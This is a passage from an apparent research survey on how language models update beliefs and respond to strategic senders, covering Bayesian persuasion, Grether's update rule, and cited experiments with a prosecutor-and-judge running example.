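He et al. found that models move further in the direction of their initial opinion, while Kawada and Kellis found that models give that opinion too little weight. With no other influence, a prior weight of 0.4 would lower a belief of 0.8 to 0.64 and raise a belief of 0.2 to 0.36. The Martingale Score would then be strongly negative, but the observed scores were mostly positive.

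The results may differ because the models read different kinds of text between the two measurements. In one study, the model read its own reasoning, which tended to support its initial opinion, and in the other it read someone else's answer. A model that gives too much weight to written text, and too little to an opinion it has not written down, would produce both results. It would treat its own arguments as new evidence, much as Falck's models did with the data they had invented. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

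The ProteinWorld results are compatible with both. When the prompt gives the prior and likelihoods, the problem has one correct answer, and the model can check each step of its arithmetic. A model reasoning about an opinion has to choose which arguments to consider and decide how strong they are, and applying Bayes' rule correctly will not fix a poor choice of arguments.

A designer can test whether a model misapplies Bayes' rule or misjudges the strength of the evidence by presenting the same evidence in two ways. One prompt tells the model, acting as judge, how often the prosecutor's investigation returns "guilty" for guilty and for innocent defendants. The other describes the investigation in words, without these rates. Suppose the model correctly puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 with the rates, but puts it at 0.7 without them. The model can apply Bayes' rule, but seems to overestimate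 how well the investigation separates the guilty from the innocent. Adding the rates to the prompt would probably help it more than asking it to reason longer.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Further training can also change how a model updates. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined what had changed in the trained models.

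In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, from −1 to 1, and prefers the flight with the highest total of weight times feature. After each round, the model learns which flight the user preferred. The ideal Bayesian keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, updates these probabilities after each round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected total.

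Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the Bayesian's recommendations and another on the flights the user really preferred. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the first copy agreed with the Bayesian 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. The original model agreed with it about as often as chance, which is one in three.

A model learns more from a Bayesian's guesses than from the right answers, probably because the guesses better show how to use evidence. Each guess depends only on the evidence so far, whereas the right answer in the early rounds depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. However, the comparison favors the copy trained to imitate the Bayesian, because the researchers scored both copies on agreement with the Bayesian.

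Other results suggest that the first copy learned more than a list of good answers. When it disagreed with the Bayesian, it gave the Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the Bayesian's last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the second copy. The first copy's uncertainty also followed the Bayesian's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either copy's agreement with the Bayesian.

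Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations. They calculated which flight those beliefs implied and compared it with the copy's choice. The copy trained on the Bayesian's answers did about as well as its beliefs allowed, so its remaining errors came mainly from the beliefs. The other copy did not use all the information in its beliefs. When the researchers transferred beliefs from the first copy to the second, the second copy's choices matched the Bayesian's more often, but still less often than the first copy's did.

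Training can therefore improve how a model uses its beliefs without making those beliefs correct. A judge who updates perfectly will still acquit under the prosecutor's scheme if she starts from a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A model that agrees with the Bayesian 84 percent of the time also makes a different recommendation about one time in six. Since all four of Tsvilodub's test sets concern flights, an information designer who wants to use such a model as a judge should test it again with forensic reports.

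The repeated letter-counting games showed that practice within a conversation does not replace this training. The feedback in those games indicated only whether an answer was correct, which is less informative than a Bayesian's recommendation at every step.

### Keeping the beliefs outside the model

A designer who can't retrain the model can have a separate program do the updating. BED-LLM, a system that Choudhury and colleagues published in 2026, does this for twenty questions. The model suggests possible answers and questions, and estimates how likely each possible answer is to produce a "yes". The program keeps the list of possibilities, gives them equal probability and picks the next question by its expected information gain:

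expected information gain = current entropy − average entropy after the answer

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms have base 2. If 16 animals are equally likely, a question that splits them eight and eight reduces entropy by 1 bit, while one that splits them twelve and four reduces it by an average of 0.81 bits.

Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a prompt that told the model to do all of this itself. Three recent reasoning models identified as many animals with the prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes more. BED-LLM had helped earlier models, so this is good evidence that recent ones need less support in this game.

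But a model can identify the right animal while giving it the wrong probability, because it only has to rank that animal first. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can replace the program when a scheme depends on reaching exactly 0.5. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, partly because the probabilities models give in separate conversations can contradict each other.

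Such a program would give the designer a receiver with a known prior and a known update rule. For the prosecutor's scheme, it would calculate 0.5 every time. But the model may still supply the likelihoods, and those can be wrong. The model may also fail to use the program's answer when it acts, as the models in Kawada and Kellis's puzzles failed to use their own checks. It is safest to have the program make the decision as well. Otherwise, the designer should test whether the model's choices follow the number it receives.

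### When to expect near-Bayesian updating

The evidence supports different expectations for different tasks:

| Condition | What a designer can expect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives the prior and likelihoods, the posterior has a simple formula, and the model reasons | Near-exact updates, if the model has enough tokens to finish | Filbry and colleagues |
| The same information, but an immediate answer | Often the right ranking from newer models, with the wrong probabilities | Filbry and colleagues |
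| Known probabilities, but no simple formula | Near-exact updates if the model can run code, and possibly invented results if it can't | Filbry and colleagues |
| Related reports, with their dependence stated in numbers | Near-exact updates from the two strongest models tested | Shao and colleagues |
| A long list of equally strong items | Nearly equal weights with reasoning, at a cost that grows with the list | Xue and colleagues |
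| Simple factual clues whose likelihoods the model has to judge | Mostly consistent updates over about ten clues from the best model tested with reasoning | Filbry and colleagues |
| Open-ended arguments | Drift toward the initial opinion, even with instructions to think critically | He and colleagues |
| An answer proposed by a user or tool | Too little weight on the model's prior, and adoption of answers it can recognize as invalid | Kawada and Kellis |
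| Training on a Bayesian's answers to the same kind of task | Closer agreement with Bayes' rule, within the limits of the model's beliefs | Tsvilodub and colleagues |

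## How models respond to signals from a strategic sender

The coin flips, letter counts and invented proteins in the earlier tests came from researchers who weren't trying to influence what the model concluded. A strategic sender chooses each message for its effect on the receiver. The probability of a message in each state then depends on the sender's policy, the rule for choosing what to send, so the receiver has to consider why the sender chose this message over another.

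Suppose the prosecutor orders three independent forensic tests, each right 65 percent of the time. He shows the judge a single result, "guilty". She knows that he ordered three tests, and she starts from a probability of 0.5:

| How the prosecutor chooses what to show | Likelihood ratio of one "guilty" result | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| He picks one of the three results at random | 1.86 | 0.65 |
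| He shows one "guilty" result if he has any | 1.32 | 0.57 |
| He shows every "guilty" result he has | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Under the last policy, she can infer from a single "guilty" result that the other two tests came back "innocent", so the result lowers her belief in guilt. A model that always answers 0.65 would do well on neutral evidence but badly against either selective prosecutor.

The receiver avoids this guesswork when the sender commits to a scheme, because she knows the scheme before she reads the message. Economists call the game without commitment cheap talk. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two games using the example of a professor who grades students for a recruiter. One student in three is excellent. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring an excellent student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. If the professor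 can commit to praising all the excellent students and half of the weak ones, two thirds of the students get jobs. If he can't commit, he will want to praise everybody. The recruiter expects this, so he ignores the praise and hires nobody.

### Reading an opponent's bets

In poker, a bet is a signal from someone who may want to mislead, and its meaning depends on how that player bets with good and bad hands. Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs were slightly closer to a posterior that ignored the opponent's actions than to one that used them. The difference was only 0.014 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, so this is weak evidence that the model ignored the bets.

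Ilanyan and Jain also found that the model put the probability that its opponent held a "trash" hand at 17 percent, when the correct figure was 66 percent. They attribute this error to the model neglecting the base rate, or how common such hands are to begin with. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct ones was only about 0.06, so the correct updates accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the model's updates.

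Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model moved its belief by a nearly fixed amount, however strong the evidence was. A sender therefore gains little from strong evidence, since weak evidence moves the model's belief about as far. The result comes from one model released in 2024. Some of the mismatch could also come from different assumptions about how often the opponent bluffs, because a receiver who expects fewer bluffs should draw a different conclusion from the same bet.

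### Courtroom evidence in a chosen order

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game much like the prosecutor's. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trial into items of evidence and rated how strongly each supported or contradicted guilt. A language model acting as the court then read the items in three equal batches, without the ratings, and decided after each batch whether to convict.

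A fixed script presented the evidence, starting with the items most favorable to conviction in the "prosecution" condition and reversing that order in the "defense" condition. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to a sender's ordering of evidence, not to two lawyers arguing with each other.

Without instructions on how to update, the larger models formed beliefs that correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors in trials whose items were roughly independent. Smaller models' beliefs were more scattered. The Bayesian posteriors are uncertain because they are based on Gemini's ratings. When 35 crowdworkers reviewed 435 items, they changed the annotations of 229, and their adjusted strength ratings correlated with the originals at 0.65 and 0.62.

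All six models convicted more often under the prosecution order, even when Cheng and colleagues told them to follow Bayes' rule. They interpret this as a primacy bias, a tendency to give early evidence too much weight. But some of the gap is reasonable, because the two courts have read different evidence after the first batch, and a Bayesian should convict more often after reading the stronger items. Both courts have read everything only after the third batch, so only a gap at that point violates Bayes' rule. A court that knew the prosecutor presents stronger items first should also discount the first batch, because it would expect weaker ones to follow.

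### Telling a model which rule to follow

Cheng and colleagues also put the equation of an update rule in the prompt. One rule, affine distortion, mixes the Bayesian posterior with the prior:

new belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

They set χ to 0.5, which moves the receiver only half as far as Bayes' rule would. They also used Grether's rule with an exponent of 1 on the prior odds and 2 on the likelihood ratio, which makes the receiver overreact. After the first batch of evidence, the models convicted in these shares of cases, with the defense order first in each pair and the prosecution order second:

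| Model | Bayes' rule | Affine distortion | Grether's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% / 87% | 3% / 26% | 40% / 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 87% | 5% / 37% | 58% / 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% / 56% | 0% / 7% | 41% / 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% / 94% | 50% / 98% | 70% / 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% / 85% | 5% / 47% | 59% / 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% / 47% | 9% / 41% | 54% / 74% |

The results don't fully fit Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that large models can follow such rules and small ones can't do so consistently. GPT-OSS-120B showed no clear reduction under affine distortion, while the smallest model changed in the expected direction under both rules. A third rule, motivated updating, lets the weight on the prior vary with the evidence. It lowered conviction rates for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek but raised them for Llama-3.3-70B.

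The conviction rates also can't show that a model calculated its belief from the equation. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and convicts whenever her belief is above 0.5. Halving the change in her belief (affine distortion) or squaring the likelihood ratio (this version of Grether's rule) never changes which side of 0.5 she ends up on, so her conviction rate should be the same as under Bayes' rule. The rates differ if she demands more certainty. At a threshold of 0.7, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 under Bayes' rule, 9 under affine distortion and 1.5 under Grether's rule.

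The researchers did not give the models a numerical threshold for conviction, so the models may have set a high one because the setting was a criminal court. But a model that simply acquitted more often when the prompt described cautious updating would produce a similar pattern. A designer who wants a receiver with a particular updating rule should therefore compare the receiver's stated beliefs with the rule's predictions, then measure its threshold separately.

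Cheng and colleagues made this comparison when they trained three small models to follow the equations, rewarding each model for stating a belief close to the one the rule implied. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.27 to 0.17 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Mistral-7B. The remaining errors are far too large for the prosecutor's best scheme.

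Training on one rule did not reliably help with others. Models trained only on Grether's rule became more accurate when told to follow Bayes' rule, a special case of Grether's. But all three became less accurate at motivated updating, with errors rising from about 0.19 to 0.26.

An equation may still control a model better than a character description. Cheng and colleagues estimated the two exponents of Grether's rule and a conviction threshold for each of 446 historical court sessions. In ten of those sessions, five of seven models matched more of the real verdicts when prompted with the fitted equation than when prompted with a persona. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, from 71 to 80 percent, while the two Llama models did slightly worse with the equation. The equations had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had fitted them to verdicts from the same sessions and gave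 the persona prompts only a rough version of the result.

Even a receiver that applies its update rule correctly has to decide how strong a message is. In one of the study's transcripts, a con artist asks a GPT-5 model for a donation and cites an invented audit. The prompt tells the receiver to use Grether's rule with an exponent of 0.17 on the likelihood ratio, so it should barely react. But it puts the probability that the donation is worthwhile at 0.65 and gives $40 of its $100. If it started from a probability of 0.5, it must have given the message a likelihood ratio of about 37. Two messages later, the receiver is still following the same rule but interprets its payoffs differently, calculates that any donation lowers its payoff, and gives nothing.

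### When the sender describes his own honesty

A sender without a commitment device can try to describe his policy in the message itself. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had language models do this in everyday persuasion. A car seller, for instance, might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he is lying when he calls it good. He always calls a good car good, so his praise has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A buyer who starts with a 0.5 probability that the car is good and believes this description should move to 0.56.

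But the buyer has no particular reason to believe the seller's description of his policy, because the seller already knows the state of the car when he gives it and doesn't have to follow it. A strategic receiver should therefore treat the 80 percent as another claim by the seller.

The receivers in the study were five models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5. In each scenario they could accept or reject a proposal, and the payoffs made rejection slightly better if they learned nothing. Some prompts taught the receiver to apply Bayes' rule and choose the action with the higher expected payoff. Averaged over eight models acting as the sender, the receivers accepted simple appeals at these rates:

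| What the prompt gave the receiver | Taught Bayes' rule | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario, its prior and its payoffs | 46% | 72% |
| The scenario, with an instruction to be rational | 81% | 77% |

Teaching receivers Bayes' rule made them more resistant when they were also given a prior and payoffs to use with it, but not when they had to supply these themselves. The lesson also failed to protect them when GPT-5, as the sender, did the calculation for them in a message with explicit probabilities and expected payoffs. Both kinds of receiver then accepted 98 percent of the time, even with their own prior and payoffs in the prompt.

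Both a gullible receiver and a perfect Bayesian can have a high acceptance rate. Suppose accepting gains 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, and the receiver's prior for the good state is 0.48. A sender that can truly commit to a signaling policy could get a perfect Bayesian to accept 96 percent of the time. To tell the two kinds of receiver apart, a designer needs to know whether the receiver used the description of the sender's policy.

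He and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the messages that DeepSeek-V3.1 had written. In messages with calculations, removing the description of the policy lowered acceptance only from 98 to 95 percent, while removing the calculated posterior and payoffs lowered it to 88 percent. The receivers therefore seem to have relied more on the sender's conclusion than on the policy that was supposed to justify it. In messages without calculations, removing the policy lowered acceptance from 84 to 74 percent among receivers that had learned Bayes' rule and barely changed it among the others.

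These rates measure actions, so they don't show how far the receivers' beliefs moved. A naive receiver might also trust a sender more when the sender doesn't mention lying, which would hide some of the effect of removing the policy. But the human part of the study supports the same conclusion. Several of its 25 volunteers said that they hadn't checked the calculations carefully but that a structured numerical argument looked reasonable.

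*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts the sender's signaling scheme in the receiver's prompt, so the receiver does not have to rely on the sender's own account of it. The sender and the receiver are both language models, in settings such as recommendation letters and courtrooms. An algorithm searches for a better prompt for each side against the other's current prompts, and repeats this until neither side can improve.

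Li and colleagues also impose an obedience constraint, under which the receiver must have no reason to depart from a recommendation. The prosecutor's scheme only just satisfies it, because the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she convicts. They report that their method reproduces the classical results. This shows that prompts can produce receivers that play the game as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show what a model would do with an ordinary prompt, because the search and the constraint both push the receivers toward the predicted behavior.

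### Receivers that refuse a scheme

A receiver can also satisfy every assumption about belief and still refuse to cooperate. Lin and colleagues point out that if she knows the scheme and both sides' payoffs, she can calculate before any message arrives what each side will get. She can then choose a rule for responding to the whole scheme, such as following the recommendations if the scheme gives her at least as much as it gives the sender, and otherwise ignoring every message.

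In the grading example, let η be the probability that the professor praises a weak student. If η is at most 1/2 and the recruiter hires everyone he praises, their average payoffs per student are

professor: (1 + 2η)/3

recruiter: (1 − 2η)/3

If the recruiter is obedient, the professor chooses η = 1/2, which gives him a payoff of 2/3 and her a payoff of 0. If she announces the rule above and he believes her, he does best by being completely honest, and each of them gets 1/3.

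She may lose something by carrying out the threat. At η = 1/4, she would get 1/6 by obeying and nothing by refusing, so refusing makes sense only if it leads to better schemes later. At η = 1/2, she loses nothing by refusing, because the professor has already taken the whole gain. The judge is in the same position, because she gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. If the prosecutor cut x to 1/3, her correct verdicts would rise from 70 to about 77 in 100, and she would have a reason to cooperate.

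Lin and colleagues tested whether language models bargain over such schemes. They first gave five models bargaining and persuasion problems with known solutions. They kept the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers correlated with those solutions at 0.89 and 0.85. The models then played repeated games in which one side proposed a scheme and the other could accept or refuse it.

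When the sender always made the proposal, o3 playing the sender kept an average of 0.66 out of a possible 0.67, and o3 playing the receiver usually agreed at once. When the two sides took turns proposing, the player whose proposal succeeded averaged 0.49, whereas an equal split would have given each player 0.33. A mixture of equal splits and complete wins would produce about the same average and standard deviation (0.17).

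The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the theory does. A model that understood the game got a better deal when it could make proposals, but it did not hold out for one when it could only accept or refuse. The prompt may partly explain why it did not hold out, because it included an instruction to prefer any strategy with a higher expected payoff, however small the improvement. A receiver with a different prompt, or one that cares about fairness, might refuse more often.

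### Testing a receiver inside the game

A model that calculates posteriors accurately from neutral evidence may still misjudge a message from a strategic sender, because the likelihoods depend on the sender's policy for choosing messages. The poker and courtroom experiments did not give the same model the same evidence from a neutral source, so they can't show how much accuracy it loses when the sender is strategic. A designer can measure this loss by keeping the message fixed and changing only the information the model receives about the sender.

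The prosecutor would disclose his scheme in the prompt, along with the prior probability of guilt, 0.3, and then vary x, the chance that an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" signal. As x rises from 0 to 1, the judge's belief in guilt after a "guilty" signal should fall from 1 to 0.3. A model that gives the same answer for every x is responding to the word "guilty" and ignoring the scheme.

If the scheme is undisclosed, the prompt would say only that the prosecutor designed the investigation and wants a conviction. This version has no single correct answer, but the test designer can ask the model in a separate conversation to estimate how often such an investigation would return "guilty" for an innocent defendant. If the estimate is 60 percent, and the model also expects a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant, then its probability of guilt after a "guilty" result should be about 0.42.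 A model that gives 0.42 is applying its own assumptions about the sender correctly, though they differ from the test designer's, whereas a model that gives 0.70 is not using its own assumptions.

It also matters who discloses x. To test this, the system prompt can state the value of x in some conversations, and the prosecutor can claim the same value in his message in others. If the model's belief shifts by the same amount in both cases, the model is relying on the prosecutor's claim about his own policy as much as on the system prompt, and he could gain by claiming a stricter investigation than the one he ran.

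The designer should record both the receiver's verdict and its stated belief, whether the signal is "guilty", "innocent" or silence. If the receiver will meet the sender repeatedly, the test should also run over many rounds and let the receiver refuse the scheme or propose another. A receiver that obeys in a single round may behave differently when refusing could lead to a better scheme.

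## Designing signals when the update rule is known

A designer who has measured how a receiver updates its beliefs can choose signals for that receiver instead of for a Bayesian. The designer fits an update rule to the receiver's answers, checks that the rule predicts new cases, computes the best signaling scheme for the rule, and tests that scheme on the receiver.

### Fitting Grether's rule

Grether proposed a rule in 1980 that de Clippel and Zhang call the most common description of non-Bayesian updating:

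posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule has both exponents equal to 1. A receiver with α below 1 gives its prior too little weight, which economists call base-rate neglect. A receiver with β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and one with β above 1 overreacts. Taking logarithms gives an equation that a designer can fit by ordinary linear regression:

log posterior odds = c + α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

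The constant c captures any general bias toward one answer. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, applies this regression to a task in which the model judges which of two urns a ball came from.

If the answers contain no noise, three of them are enough to find the three unknowns:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Stated posterior | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 2 |
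| 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.33 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1/2 |

At a prior of 0.5, the log prior odds are zero, so the first two rows depend only on c and β. The answers in those rows are symmetric, so c is 0. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 only doubled the odds, so β is 0.5. In the last row, prior odds of 1/4 also doubled, so α is 1.

Real answers are noisy, so the designer needs many more cases. He also has to vary the prior as well as the evidence, because if every case has a prior of 0.3, the regression can't separate α from c. Finally, he has to check what the letters mean in each paper, because *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) puts α on the evidence and β on the prior.

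That study also deals with noise in stated priors, which can make the estimate of α too low, by using the true prior as an instrument. The regression then relies only on the variation in stated priors that the true prior predicts. A designer can do the same by varying the base rate in the prompt and asking the model for its prior each time.

The signal designer should calculate the likelihood ratio from the rates in his own scheme. When the evidence has no known rates, asking the model for the ratio directly is risky. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking for the logarithm of the ratio in one call gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign, and that scoring the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better.

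Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they can't go into the regression unchanged. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, had this problem with data from people. They treated such answers as beliefs beyond a cutoff, and found that their conclusions held when they dropped the answers or replaced them with values like 0.00001. A designer should run the same check, since a few extreme answers can change the slope a lot.

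### Checking the rule on new cases

A rule can fit the cases it was fitted to and still fail on the designer's scheme. Mu and colleagues tested this by showing people balls drawn from one of two cages and asking which cage was more likely. They fitted an extended version of Grether's rule, with noise in the final choice, to trials with six balls. It predicted choices fairly well in trials with seven balls and different cages, even though a high count now favored the other cage. But when they fitted the rule again to the seven-ball trials, the coefficients changed significantly. The rule can therefore change even when average predictions are good, so a designer should check the errors near the belief at which the receiver switches actions.

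The update rule may also change with the model. Mu and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the same kinds of task. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, GPT-4 usually identified that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o was close to Bayesian, so a scheme fitted to one of these models would have been wrong for the next.

Choices alone reveal less about the rule than stated probabilities do. A judge who convicts at 0.5 switches where

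α × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio = 0

if c is 0. Doubling or halving both exponents leaves this point unchanged, so a judge with both equal to 0.5 convicts on exactly the same evidence as a Bayesian. For a single message and a threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor needs only the ratio of α to β. If the threshold is 0.7, or if he plans to send several messages, he needs both exponents.

The form of the update rule also matters, because two rules can give the same result for moderate evidence and different results for strong evidence. Suppose one judge has α = 1 and β = 0.5, and another always moves halfway from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. From a prior of 0.3, both reach 0.5 only when the evidence would move a Bayesian to 0.7. Conclusive proof of guilt moves the first judge to 1, but the second only to 0.65. The designer should therefore include some very strong evidence among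 the test cases.

### The prosecutor and a distorted judge

Suppose the judge has a prior of 0.3, convicts at 0.5, and follows Grether's rule with α = 1. As before, the investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share x of the innocent. She convicts after "guilty" if

(3/7) × (1/x)^β ≥ 1

so the largest share the prosecutor can use is x = (3/7)^(1/β).

At β = 0.5, the Bayesian scheme with x = 3/7 takes the judge to only 0.40, and convictions fall from 60 percent to none. The prosecutor has to cut x to (3/7)², or 9/49. He then convicts all 30 guilty defendants in 100 and about 13 of the 70 innocent ones. The table compares four judges:

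| β | Belief a Bayesian would reach on evidence just strong enough to convict | Share of innocent who draw "guilty" in the best scheme | Convictions with the best scheme | Convictions with the Bayesian scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 39% | 57% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 65% | 76% | 60% |

An exponent of 2 is plausible, since *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates a weight of 2.2 on the evidence and 0.68 on the prior in data from a belief-updating experiment.

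A wrong estimate of β does much more harm in one direction than in the other. The prosecutor loses 2.7 convictions per 100 defendants if he designs for β = 0.9 and the judge turns out to be Bayesian, but he loses all 60 if he designs for a Bayesian judge and her β is 0.9. A small safety margin is therefore worth including even when he thinks he knows the rule, and it matters more when he is unsure of β.

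The judge does better here when she underreacts to evidence, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. At β = 0.5 she reaches 87 correct verdicts in 100, compared with 70 for the Bayesian. At β = 2 she reaches only 54, fewer than if she had acquitted everyone. Similarly, De Clippel and Zhang find that when a firm tries to persuade a customer to buy, a customer biased against the product may end up better off on average.

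### Testing the scheme on the model

The prosecutor can now disclose the scheme in the prompt, give the model the message "guilty" in many fresh conversations, and count the convictions. He should also send "innocent" in others to confirm that the model acquits. The test should cover several values of x, because the best scheme leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and a noisy judge would then convict only half the time.

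Mu and colleagues describe this kind of noise with a formula that, for a correct verdict worth 1, gives

probability of convicting = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − 2p)/σ])

where p is the judge's belief and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose β is 0.5 and σ is 0.05. With x at 9/49, the judge is at 0.5 after "guilty" and the prosecutor gets convictions in 21 percent of cases instead of 43. If he cuts x to 0.10, her belief after "guilty" rises to 0.58, she convicts on that message 95 percent of the time, and the overall rate is 35 percent. Cutting x much further lowers the rate again, because fewer innocent defendants draw "guilty".

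He can choose x without trusting the formula by measuring how often the model convicts at each x, multiplying that by the share of defendants who would get the "guilty" message, and picking the x with the highest product. If the results differ from the prediction, the model's stated beliefs help show why. If they match the update rule, the assumed threshold for action is probably wrong; otherwise, the problem is probably the rule itself.

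### When the standard method still works

To find his best payoff against a Bayesian receiver, the sender plots his payoff at each posterior and draws the lowest concave curve over the plot. Economists call this method concavification. De Clippel and Zhang prove that it still works for any receiver who systematically distorts updated beliefs, their term for one whose posterior depends only on the prior and the posterior a Bayesian would have reached. The only change is that the sender calculates his payoff at each Bayesian posterior from what the distorted receiver would do there.

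Grether's rule belongs to this class. The likelihood ratio equals the Bayesian posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so the rule becomes

distorted odds = (prior odds)^(α − β) × (Bayesian posterior odds)^β

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a prior of 0.3, the distorted odds reach 1 when the Bayesian posterior is 0.7. The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 below 0.7 and 1 at or above it. The lowest concave curve on or above this plot rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at 0.7, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent, which matches the earlier answer.

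When α is not 1, even an empty message moves the belief, for instance from 0.3 to 0.40 when α is 0.5. The sender should therefore compare the height of the curve with his payoff from sending nothing.

The designer also can't assume that recommending an action is enough. For example, a machine has a fault in part A, B or C, each equally likely. Report 1 always appears if the fault is in A, and report 2 always appears if it is in B. If the fault is in C, each report appears half the time. After either report, a Bayesian gives C a probability of 1/3, but a receiver with α = 1 and β = 2 squares the likelihoods and gives C only 0.2. If this receiver keeps the machine running only when the probability of C is below 0.25, it does so after both reports. But if the designer replaces both reports with the single message "keep running", that message appears wherever the fault is and so carries no information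 about it. The probability of C stays at 1/3, and the receiver stops the machine.

De Clippel and Zhang show that Grether's rule can cause this failure whenever β differs from 1 and there are three or more states. The designer should then keep messages separate even if they lead to the same action, though he never needs more messages than there are states. With only two states, as in the prosecutor's case, he can safely just recommend actions as long as a higher Bayesian posterior always gives a higher distorted one.

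### Copies and wording fall outside the class

De Clippel and Zhang also prove that a receiver belongs to the class only if any two messages with the same likelihood ratios lead to the same belief. A designer can test a model for this. Suppose one message appears for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 40 percent of innocent ones, and another for 20 and 10 percent. Both have a ratio of 2, so from the same prior they should produce the same belief. If the model's beliefs differ by more than noise, no single distortion function describes how it updates.

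Double counting fails this test, because three copies of a report have the same likelihood ratio as one but move the receiver further. De Clippel and Zhang give a less obvious example, in which two related test results are jointly as probable in one state as in the other. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but a receiver who treats the results as independent moves to between 0.69 and 0.80, depending on how often the other combinations of results occur.

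Wording and layout cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues changed models' probabilities just by splitting one document into several records. In another 48 items, regrouping also shifted the decisions of all four models tested, by different amounts. The order effects that Cheng and colleagues found are another example if they persist after the court has read everything.

A designer can often bring the receiver's update rule back into the class by keeping the presentation constant. De Clippel and Zhang note that if every result arrives as K exact copies, a receiver who counts each copy as separate evidence follows Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = K. Similarly, if every message uses the same template, number of records and order, the fitted rule includes the effect of that layout and applies only to it.

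### Splitting information over time

A sender gains nothing by splitting information into a sequence of messages for a Bayesian receiver, because a single message can always produce the same final beliefs with the same probabilities. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows that for many receivers whose updating is distorted, a sequence can work better than a single message.

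For example, if the halfway judge has a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor can get 43 percent of defendants convicted with one investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction x = 9/49 of the innocent. The other 57 percent are all innocent, but after an "innocent" result the judge moves only halfway to zero and still gives guilt a probability of 0.15. The prosecutor can then order a second test for them that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 9/289 of the innocent, about 3 percent. A "guilty" result would move a Bayesian from 0.15 to 0.85, so it moves this judge halfway, to 0.5, and she convicts. This raises the overall conviction rate to 44.6 percent.

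The gain is larger if the judge needs a belief of 0.7 to convict. One piece of conclusive proof leaves her at 0.65, so no single message can produce a conviction. A second piece takes her to 0.825, so the prosecutor can convict at least the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor can't exploit the judge with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in this way, although the best single scheme against her is the same. After "innocent", her belief in guilt is 0, and no later message changes it. More generally, when α is 1 she multiplies her odds by a power of each likelihood ratio, so the result is the same whether the evidence comes together or in pieces. Kobayashi (2026) calls this property divisibility in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* and proves that, under mild conditions, timing matters to no sender if the receiver's rule is divisible, and matters to some sender if it isn't. Grether's rule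 is divisible only when α is 1, whatever β is.

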